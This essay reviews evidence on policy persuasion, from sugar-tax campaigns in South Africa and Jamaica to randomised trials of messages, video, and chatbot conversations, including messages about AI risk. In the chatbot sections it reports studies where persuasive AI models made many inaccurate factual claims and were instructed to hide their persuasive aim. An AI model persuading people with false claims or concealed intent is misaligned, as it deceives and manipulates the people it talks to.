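In 2016 the South African government proposed a tax of roughly 20% on sugary drinks. From October 2016 to June 2017 the Healthy Living Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, ran a campaign called "Are You Drinking Yourself Sick?" with support from Vital Strategies, a global health organisation. One television advertisement used animation to show sugar entering the blood of a father and daughter and building up as fat around their organs. Another followed a woman who drank 50 teaspoons of sugar in a day. Some billboards asked the public to support the tax. Newspaper advertisements headed "Whose side are you on?" addressed policymakers.

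*Results of a Mass Media Campaign in South Africa* (Murukutla, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) reports face-to-face interviews with 1,000 adults just before the campaign and 1,000 just after, in cities in three provinces where the advertisements ran. Support for the government's proposal rose from 43% to 58%. Chance differences between samples of this size could account for about 4 of those 15 points.

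After the campaign, 55% of people remembered at least one of its advertisements. Among them 62% supported the tax, compared with 54% of everyone else. The researchers treat this difference as evidence of the campaign's independent effect, so it is worth working out how much of the rise it could explain:

rise in support = (support among the unaware afterwards − support before) + (gap between aware and unaware × share aware)

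For South Africa, the first part is 54 − 43, or 11 points, and the second is 8 × 0.55, or 4.4 points. They add up to 15.4 rather than 15 because the published percentages are rounded. So even if seeing the advertisements caused the whole gap, their direct contribution would be less than a third of the rise. With this many respondents, the gap could plausibly be from 2 to 14 points, which would put that contribution between 1 and 8 points.

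Murukutla and colleagues adjusted the comparison for age, gender, living standard and television viewing, and got an odds ratio of 1.46. The odds of support are the share in favour divided by the share not in favour. For people who did not remember the campaign, that is 54 ÷ 46, or 1.17. Multiplying by 1.46 gives 1.71, which corresponds to 63% support, so the adjusted gap is about 9 points, close to the unadjusted one. A press release saying that the campaign made people "46% more likely" to support the tax would be badly misleading, because the 46% is a difference in odds.

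Several things could explain the remaining 11 points. The advertising was part of a larger effort in which health researchers published evidence, advocates placed an open letter in the *Sunday Times*, and supporters of the tax spoke at public hearings. People who followed the news could have changed their minds without seeing an advertisement.

The two samples also differed. In the second, 42% of people watched more than four hours of television a week, up from 25%, and 24% described their health as fair or poor, up from 15%. People's habits seldom change that much in nine months, so the interviewers may have reached a different mix of people. Murukutla and colleagues argue that this would have made the campaign's effect harder to detect, because people with unhealthy habits are less inclined to agree with the campaign. That is a guess, and people in poor health could just as easily be more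 willing to blame sugar.

The third explanation, which is more favorable to the campaign, is that people who remembered it won over friends who had never seen the advertisements. Of those who remembered it, 74% said they had discussed it with someone. If they did persuade friends, the campaign caused some of the rise among people who were unaware of it.

Other answers in the survey suggest that opinion was changing for reasons beyond the advertisements. The share of people who wanted policies to discourage junk food and sugary drinks rose from 67% to 76%, but after the campaign, people who remembered it were no more likely to want such policies (75%) than people who did not (78%).

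These two surveys can't show whether the campaign caused almost none of the 15-point rise or most of it. An effect near 4 points is more plausible than one near 15, because health campaigns usually change behaviour by only a few points, and road safety advertising without police enforcement made no measurable difference.

### Why remembering a campaign is a poor measure of seeing it

The 4.4-point figure rests on the assumption that the advertisements made people support the tax. But people who already favoured it may have been more likely to notice and remember the advertisements, a problem that Murukutla and colleagues acknowledge and call selective attention.

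A small amount of selective attention could produce the survey's result. About 584 of the 1,000 people interviewed after the campaign supported the tax. Suppose the advertisements changed nobody's mind, but 58% of supporters remembered them, compared with 50% of everyone else. Support would then be 62% among people who remembered the campaign and 54% among those who didn't, as in the survey. Adjusting for age or television viewing doesn't rule this out, since two people of the same age who watch the same programmes can still differ in how much they care about sugar.

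The survey also found that 45% of people who remembered the campaign said they were drinking more water than six months earlier, compared with 39% of those who didn't remember it. Murukutla and colleagues suggest that an unrelated social media campaign promoting water, rather than this one, might explain the difference. If people who noticed one campaign were also more likely to notice others, another campaign could also explain the link between remembering this one and supporting the tax.

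Measuring awareness can also understate a campaign's effect, because some people take in an advertisement's message but forget where they got it, and a survey counts them as unaware. The researchers stress this error, but nobody knows which of the two errors was larger in South Africa.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how much advertising ran in each place instead of asking people what they remember. *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes an American study by Niederdeppe and colleagues that combined a national survey with the volume of anti-smoking advertising in each media market. Where more advertisements ran, more people supported banning smoking indoors, but support for banning tobacco advertising was no higher. Supporters' better memory of advertisements cannot explain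 this result, but campaigners may have bought more airtime in places that were already sympathetic. An AI campaign could avoid that problem too by choosing at random which cities see its advertisements first and surveying all of them.

### Jamaica, where knowledge fell

The Heart Foundation of Jamaica led a similar campaign, again with support from Vital Strategies, in four phases from November 2017 to March 2019. It reused the South African advertisement about the woman's day of sugary drinks. *How the "Are We Drinking Ourselves Sick?" Communication Campaign Built Support* (Christian, Maharjan and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of about 1,500 adults before the campaign and similar numbers halfway through and at the end. Recall was 85% halfway through and 82% at the end. Support for the tax was 55% before the campaign, 61% halfway through and 59% at the end.

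| | South Africa | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the tax before | 43% | 55% |
| Support after | 58% | 59% |
| Rise in points | 15 | 4 |
| Share who remembered the campaign | 55% | 82% |
| Support among people who remembered it | 62% | 61% |
| Support among people who did not | 54% | 51% |
| Gap × share aware, in points | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The adjusted odds ratio for supporting the tax was also 1.46 in Jamaica. But if the advertisements caused the whole 10-point gap, they added 8.2 points to national support, twice the actual rise, and support would have fallen by about 4 points without them. A fall is possible, because the drinks industry was campaigning against such policies at the time. It's also possible that the campaign did little and the gap exists mostly because people who already supported the tax were more likely to notice the advertisements.

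High recall makes comparing people who remember a campaign with people who don't less reliable, because when 82% remember it, the rest are an unusual group. In the final survey, 41% of people who never watched television were unaware of the campaign, compared with 13% of those who watched most often. Christian and colleagues adjusted for more factors than the South African evaluators did, including television, radio and newspapers, but they had only 271 unaware people left to compare.

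The rise in support over time was small and might be due to chance, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.17 and an interval starting at 1.00. Most of the gain came in the first half of the campaign, which was about health. The advertisements that explicitly asked viewers to back a tax ran only in the last phase, and support afterwards was no higher than halfway through. Christian and colleagues say the later phases were shorter and had a smaller budget.

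Surprisingly, fewer Jamaicans knew the risks of sugary drinks after the campaign than before it. The share who knew that the drinks raise the risk of diabetes fell from 84% to 77%, and for obesity it fell from 78% to 67%. The share who thought regular exercise would protect them rose from 39% to 46%, even though one advertisement had warned that exercise does not cancel out the harm. The researchers suggest that competing campaigns, including ones promoting physical activity, confused people. They also argue that their own campaign protected people's knowledge, because 78% of those who remembered it knew about diabetes, compared with 71% of the others. But 78% is still lower than the 84% in the whole population before the campaign, and attentive people would know more about health anyway.

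Support for the tax rose slightly while knowledge of the reasons for it fell, so the campaign does not seem to have worked by teaching people facts. In other settings, though, beliefs about harm are linked to support for rules. Chen and colleagues surveyed 13,964 Hong Kong secondary school students and found that, among non-smokers, those who thought smoking more harmful were more likely to back each of 14 tobacco policies. Because surveys like this compare different people at one moment, they cannot show that teaching someone about a harm will make them want a law.

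In Jamaica, the planned use of the revenue affected support for a proposed tax on sugary drinks more than the campaign did. Before any advertisement ran, 55% supported the tax, but 71% supported one whose revenue went to public health programmes. Campaigners for AI rules may likewise gain more support from how a bill is drafted than from advertising it.

The organisations behind both campaigns also evaluated them. Six of the eight people who wrote the South African paper worked for Vital Strategies, and all twelve who wrote the Jamaican one worked for Vital Strategies or the Heart Foundation. To their credit, they published the fall in knowledge and the questions on which awareness made no difference. However, they tend to interpret weaknesses in the data in the campaign's favour. In the South African paper, for example, the changed sample and the imperfect measure of awareness both supposedly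 made the effect look smaller than it was. An independent evaluator might have drawn less confident conclusions from the same data.

### What became of the two taxes

South Africa's tax on sugary drinks took effect in April 2018, ten months after the campaign ended, but it was weaker than the one the public had been asked about. Vellios (2026), in *Alcohol and SSB excise tax in South Africa*, attributes the weakening to heavy lobbying by the drinks and sugar industries. The levy exempts the first 4 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and inflation has eroded it because the government has not raised the rate since 2019. Roberts, in the *Daily Maverick*, puts the levy at about 11%. The coalition that ran the campaign was still asking for 20% in 2026, but the government left the levy unchanged in that year's budget, according to CBN's *No increase in sugar tax*.

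The weaker tax still reduced sugar from drinks. In *What South Africa's sugar tax achieved*, Cejka, Piek and Waseem (2026) used manufacturers' and importers' tax returns to estimate that sugar from taxed drinks fell by about 33% within two years. Sugar from all sugary drinks fell by only about 15%, because people and producers shifted to untaxed ones.

The industry argued mainly that the tax would destroy jobs. Newspapers widely reported a forecast it had commissioned, which put the losses at between 60,600 and 70,700. Vellios cites later research that found no evidence of an effect on employment in sugar-related industries. But the share of South Africans who thought that restricting access to sugary drinks would hurt the economy was 70% before the health campaign and 69% after it. The campaign's advertisements were about disease, and people can believe that a product is harmful and also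 that regulating it destroys jobs. AI campaigners who talk only about danger would leave the same kind of objection unanswered.

Jamaica restricted sugary drinks in schools from January 2019, which was one of the campaign's aims, but the tax took much longer. More than half of Jamaicans supported one in 2017, but the government did not propose the present tax until February 2026, after Hurricane Melissa had reduced its revenue. The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported that the tax on sweetened drinks was expected to raise J$10.1 billion of the J$29.4 billion in new taxes, the first in ten years. The finance minister remarked that "it took a Category 5 hurricane for that to happen".

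After manufacturers objected, Jamaica's government dropped its plan to tax drinks by volume and taxed their sugar content instead. Williams (2026), in *Sugar tax diluted*, called this a retreat, though the new design also gives companies a reason to use less sugar. The minister defended the change, saying health had always been the measure's "underlying intent", according to Radio Jamaica News' *Gov't revises tax on sugary drinks, environmental protection levy*. The tax began on 1 May 2026 at J$0.22 per gram of added sweetener, according to the tax news site Regfollower. By September, one drinks maker had partly blamed the tax for temporarily laying off 141 workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Sugar tax, weak sales cited as Seprod temporarily lays off 141 workers* (2026).

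Supporters of the tax still credit the campaign. A commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) described greater awareness of the harms of sugary drinks as one of the campaign's major successes, although the campaign's own surveys had recorded a fall in that awareness. The campaign may have helped in a way surveys could not measure, by making the tax familiar enough for a finance minister to choose when she needed money, but the hurricane determined the timing.

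In South Africa, by contrast, the government had already proposed its tax when the advertising started, and campaigners had a specific measure to defend while officials and industry argued over it. South Africa's campaign is the more useful model for AI campaigners, who already have majority support for several rules and could time their spending to a bill. But the industry still got a smaller tax, despite 58% support for one of roughly 20%.

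## Randomised trials of policy messages on other subjects

The surveys in South Africa and Jamaica could not separate the effects of the advertisements from those of other events at the time. Randomised trials avoid that problem, and researchers have run dozens of them on support for policies such as sugar taxes and gun control.

### Evidence that a policy works, or fails

*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) pooled 36 experiments, 25 of them American and more than half about health policies. In each experiment, some people read evidence of a policy's effects, for example that a tax would cut obesity by 1.6%, while a control group read nothing about the effects.

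Showing people evidence that a policy works raised support by a standardised mean difference of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15) across 35 comparisons covering 30,858 people. Evidence that a policy fails or does harm lowered support by 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) across ten comparisons covering 5,078 people.

To turn these figures into percentages, the reviewers assumed that opinions follow a bell curve and that everyone above some cut-off counts as a supporter. A message shifts the whole curve slightly. When support is 50%, the cut-off runs through the middle of the curve, where people are most tightly packed, so a shift of 0.11 carries about 4% of the population across it. At 90% support the cut-off lies in the thin tail, and the same shift moves only 2%. (The SMD here is higher than the 0.08 that a 4-point rise gives on a yes-or-no question, because most of these studies asked people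 to rate the policy on a scale.)

| Support at the start | After evidence that the policy works | After evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 16% |
| 50% | 54% | 44% |
| 70% | 74% | 65% |
| 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 90% | 92% | 87% |

If these figures carry over to AI, good evidence would raise support for mandatory safety standards by 3 or 4 points, from about 78%. It would raise support for a pause by about 3 points, from 21% when standards are the alternative.

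The reviewers rated 26 of the 35 favourable comparisons as weak, nine as moderate and none as strong. The weak ratings are less serious than they sound, because the most common fault was that researchers had not checked whether their question about support was valid and reliable, and all the experiments assigned people at random. When the reviewers dropped the weak studies, the estimate was 0.12, almost the same as with them included. Correcting for unpublished results with trim-and-fill also changed the estimate by only 0.01.

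The estimate for evidence of failure is much less reliable. Excluding the weak studies left only three, with 1,198 people, and the effect shrank to −0.08, with an interval that included zero. Judging by the table, opponents of a rule may have a slight advantage in argument, but there are too few studies to show it.

Reynolds and colleagues also found that giving a figure for a policy's effect worked no better than saying that it has an effect, and that messages admitting uncertainty did no worse than confident ones. The review included too few studies to rule out modest differences. Still, it gives no evidence that campaigners would lose support by being honest about how uncertain AI risk is.

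A later review by some of the same researchers, *Communicating evidence about the environment's role in obesity*, was more discouraging. People who blame obesity on their surroundings, such as cheap junk food, tend to favour policies that change those surroundings more than people who blame a lack of self-control. Several teams had therefore tried to raise support for such policies by teaching people about the role of the environment. Across 20 experiments with 8,977 people, the review found no evidence that these messages changed support, or even the belief they were meant to change. The reviewers think the messages were probably too weak to shift the belief, but they allow that the belief and the support may go together without one causing the other.

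The trials in the first review suggest that people respond to evidence that a particular law would work. The obesity trials don't support the common assumption among campaigners that people who understand a problem will want the law that addresses it. Neither review compared the two approaches directly, so these findings are only a reason to test messages about what an AI rule would achieve alongside messages about danger.

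### Why trials overstate what a campaign will do

In a survey trial, people are paid to attend to the message, answer questions immediately afterwards, and hear no opposing arguments. A campaign has none of these advantages. Reynolds and colleagues say their studies cannot be used to estimate effects in the real world, where people hear competing messages.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a message's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median estimate was 14%, and the estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

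The cost of persuading a voter depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies. The researchers cautiously chose 1%. They multiplied this by the 5-point effect that remained a month after their own trial and got 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, each persuaded voter would cost $100. With the median expert's 14%, the same calculation gives about $7.

In field experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters receive leaflets, phone calls or visits from a real campaign, then compare their votes with those of a control group. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments from the United States and added nine of their own with Working America, a canvassing organisation that they advised without pay. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections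 was zero. Their best estimate for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence on those. Opposing campaigns cannot have cancelled out the effect, because they did not know which voters were in the control group.

This result is less discouraging for AI campaigners than it looks. Most voters in a general election can rely on a party label, and by election day they have already heard most of the arguments that matter to them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there are no party labels to follow. An AI safety rule resembles a ballot measure as long as the parties do not take opposite sides on it.

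Most people also know little about AI rules, which should make their opinions easier to change. Broockman and Kalla's follow-up study, which tested 291 messages on 113,742 people, found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, according to the abstract reprinted by Democracy Chronicles. Opponents of AI rules would also benefit from this lack of knowledge if they advertised first.

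Even in general elections, some campaigns have used early experiments to find voters they could persuade. In one state, Working America used these trials to decide whom to visit and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners. A campaign for AI safety rules with enough money could run similar trials before spending most of its budget.

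### Video against text

AI campaigners have put a lot of effort into films, so it matters whether film persuades better than text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested a selection from 72 clips (48 political advertisements and 24 popular videos about Covid-19) on 7,609 Americans. For each clip, they randomly assigned people to watch it, read a detailed transcript or see nothing.

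| Comparison | Political advertisements (SMD) | Covid-19 videos (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events shown really happened, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that the events were real, but it was only slightly more persuasive than a transcript. When support is near 50%, an SMD of 0.08 is equivalent to about 3 percentage points. Video's advantage might have been smaller against a well-written article, because a transcript is a dull way to present an argument. On the other hand, everyone in the trial had to look at what they were given. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video might catch the attention of more people scrolling through a news feed.

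The political advertisements also increased the importance people gave the topic relative to other issues, by 0.15 for video and 0.11 for text. Since AI's low salience is a bigger obstacle than a lack of support, this may be the more useful finding for AI campaigners. But Wittenberg and colleagues measured importance immediately after the advertisement, when people were bound to be thinking about its subject.

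### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a film or leaflet, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, a difference of about 3 to 3.6 points.

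Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. Their advertisements were videos, which may have been more persuasive than 200 words of text. They also told their chatbots to listen, show understanding and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do. In the British trials, canvassing techniques did worse than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could, and the most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence.

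The models that made the most factual claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing.

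Newer models are even better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited an AI to short messages at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to, so a campaign that used a chatbot would have to check the chatbot's claims itself.

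A chatbot campaign would have trouble getting people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot at least two messages.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Most trials measure only what people say they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave people the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The petitions came from British organisations and concerned subjects such as nuclear weapons, trees and facial recognition. A control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral, such as recycling. In the first trial, a conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage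 points. The increase in the second trial was 19.7 points.

The second trial also tested eight ways of persuading. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the methods added 23.7.

How well a method changed attitudes did not predict how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first trial and 0.18 across eight methods in the second. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because with only eight methods the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The methods also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so any link would be hard to detect.

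A more persuasive result is that opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. Several AI safety rules already have large majorities, so campaigners could make a specific request of existing supporters and keep the arguments for everyone else. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversation. They also told the chatbots to hide that they were trying to persuade, which an open campaign could not do.

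### How quickly effects fade

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran three experiments in which Americans read or watched partisan news about legalising marijuana or breaking up large technology companies. They found that the effect of a short article or clip could last up to a week, although some of the later estimates were only suggestive. Other researchers have waited longer before surveying participants again.

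| Message | Time until the second survey | Share of the effect left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion articles | Ten days to a month | About half | Earlier study summarised by Baum and colleagues |
| Chat with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |
| Video or chatbot on immigration | Five weeks | About 38% (13 points to 5) | Chen and colleagues |
| Chat with newer AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% (12.9 points to 1.9) | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues |
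| Text chat with a person | 5 to 10 months | 5% (0.4 points left, within the range of chance) | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues |

Between a third and a half of a message's effect remains after a month, and very little remains after most of a year. These figures are rough, partly because they depend on the measure. When Chen and colleagues averaged three questions about immigration on a five-point scale, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, compared with 38% on another measure.

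All the participants in these trials received the message once, whereas a campaign repeats it. Baum and colleagues wanted to know whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, but concluded that detecting this would take an unrealistic number of respondents. An earlier study they describe found that a second exposure added to the effect, but by less than the first. Repetition probably slows the fading of the effect, though nobody has measured by how much.

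Campaigners have another reason to spend their money close to a vote, which is that persuasion fades. Kalla and Broockman found that contact months before an election often changed people's minds, but the change had usually gone by election day. A signature or a letter to a representative doesn't fade, so asking for one while people are still persuaded preserves some of the effect.

### From a trial to a whole population

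A rough estimate of what a campaign will achieve needs three numbers:

rise in support = share reached × effect on those reached × fraction that lasts

The 4-point rise from Reynolds and colleagues would shrink to 1 point (4 × 0.5 × 0.5) if a campaign reached half the population and half of the effect lasted until it mattered. Both fractions are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a campaign about AI rules. They are generous but not absurd, since 55% of people in the South African survey remembered the sugar tax campaign, and opinion articles kept about half their effect for a month.

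The 4-point figure is also optimistic, because it comes from people who had to pay attention. If a real advertisement has 14% of the effect, as the median expert guessed, the 4 points fall to 0.56 and the final rise is 0.14 points. In a country with 200 million adults, that would mean 280,000 new supporters instead of 2 million.

Of the three numbers, reach varies the most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message twice as strong as the ordinary one, worth 8 points, would raise support by only 0.2 points if it reached 5% of the population and half its effect lasted. That is a fifth of the gain from showing the ordinary message to half the country.

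The formula leaves out people who pass the message on to friends, which would raise the total, and opponents who respond to it, which would lower it. Most campaigners also could not check the estimate afterwards, because polls of 1,000 people before and after a campaign are far too small to detect a 1-point rise. Each poll would need about 19,000 people to reduce the margin of error on the change to 1 point.

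## Randomised trials of messages about AI

The estimate that a good message adds about 4 points of support comes from trials on subjects such as sugar taxes. Several teams have since run similar trials about AI. Most asked people how worried they were after reading a message, and only a few asked whether people wanted a law.

### Warnings about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest trial to include questions about policy. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read nothing or one of three short statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower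 wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one included both sets of predictions and both promises. None of the statements mentioned catastrophe, so the trial is better evidence about AI and work than about AI safety.

Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
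|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (within the range of chance) |

The pooled trials on other policies would predict a rise of about 4 points from a starting level of 64%. The balanced statement produced a rise of about that size, and the pessimistic one produced a somewhat larger rise. The pessimistic statement had its largest effect in Italy (10.8 points) and a smaller one in the United States (6.3). In Germany the rise was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

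These opinions may have been easy to move because people know little about AI. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents to choose among three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, and 24% chose the right one, fewer than the third expected from random guessing.

The results were weaker for specific policies than for the vague question "Should politicians intervene?" One group of options covered stronger regulation of AI and social media, mainly to protect privacy, and breaking up the largest technology companies. Among people who said they had been paying attention, support for these options rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic statement and by 2.4 points after the optimistic one. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised to promote AI, so it is very unlikely to have persuaded people that AI companies need restraining. Reading about the subject before answering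 may have been enough to raise support.

The trial also required far more attention than an advertisement gets. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Some gave up at that point, especially younger and less educated people, which left the message groups slightly different from the control group. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match and got similar results.

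Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished trial by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation or regulating AI, but not support for traditional redistribution. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that a message about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology.

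In Battiston and colleagues' trial, however, the statements did not make people feel their own jobs were at greater risk. Those who came to want intervention seem to have been thinking about the economy as a whole.

Reading about AI may change opinion more than working with it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take tasks from a human manager or an algorithm, and surveyed them weeks later. Working for the algorithm had little effect on their views about using AI in government decisions, while factual information shifted those views significantly, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Views about government use of AI differ from support for AI safety rules, but the result gives reason to doubt that using AI more will by itself lead people to want rules.

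### Support without signatures

People who read the pessimistic statement about AI were about as willing to sign the petition as people who read nothing. The estimate is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the statement might have gained or lost a few signatures. Battiston and colleagues conclude in their abstract that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. They are more precise in their introduction, where they attribute the fall to the statements that were not pessimistic.

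This trial is therefore not proof that warnings put people off. But the warning raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points without a detectable rise in willingness to sign a petition, while the balanced statement raised demand for intervention and lowered willingness to sign. One possible reason, which the trial did not test, is that a petition seems unnecessary when a politician promises sensible action. In the British chatbot trials, too, the methods that changed the most minds did not reliably collect the most signatures.

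Across all the groups, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3%, then signed one on Change.org. The link came at the very end of the survey because the polling company would not allow it earlier. But in a March 2026 trial by the British group Social Change Lab, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Such a large difference suggests that the number of signatures depends heavily on how and when people are asked.

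Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether any statement changed how many people actually signed. Matching them would not have helped much, because about one in 15 of the people who said they would sign did so. At that rate, a 3-point change in willingness amounts to about five signatures in a group of 2,700.

Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, which asked politicians both to promote AI and to protect workers from it, and 36% chose the petition that asked only for protection. AI campaigners might therefore collect more signatures by presenting a safety rule as a way to get the benefits of AI, although real petition drives rarely offer three versions side by side.

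### Fear, hope and whether a rule would work

In her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested messages much closer to those of AI safety campaigners. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. Every article explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or it escapes human control. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

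The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found this article less credible, which limited its effect.

Roniger then asked about two policies, using wording from 2023 polls by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hope article raised it most, but its lead could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, two articles would need to differ by about 8 points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be convincing. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for the second policy, a six-month pause on some AI development. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt afraid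 and lower among those who felt hopeful.

Someone who reads that researchers are making progress on the risks has less reason to want a pause in AI development, but may well want a regulator to put that progress into practice. An organisation that campaigns for both could find that its best message for one weakens its case for the other.

People who thought regulation would be effective were also more likely to support the agency, and Roniger believes this mattered more than fear. Her view fits the trials on other policies, in which evidence that a policy works raised support for it. Her own evidence is weaker because she asked about both in the same survey and did not randomly vary whether people believed regulation works. People who already like regulation will tend to say that it works.

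She acknowledges other faults in the study. It was her first of this kind, she had one summer to write it, and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles might explain the results.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found a possible drawback of frightening messages. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society less positively than before and had less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe.

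The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners, because mandatory testing is one of the most popular AI safety rules. If frightening articles convince people that tests do not work, a campaign could increase worry about AI while weakening the case for its own proposal. But the finding is uncertain, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison in which the questions about testing changed, and that change might explain some of the fall. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, because people answered the same question both times.

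The trial's main purpose was to test vocabulary. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, while others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, at least straight after reading, so campaigners probably do not need to worry much about whether to write that an AI "thinks".

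Focusing on an individual victim seems to matter more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a trial led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim and half gave statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more.

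The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story set in an imagined future; the others came from news reports. So a danger that has not happened yet can be as vivid as one that has, if the story includes a victim. This result is about concern, though, not support for rules.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

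Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They say this distraction suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk does distract people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

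Hoes and Gilardi ran three trials between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

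The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Trial 1 (3,000 people) | Trial 2 (3,000) | Trial 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

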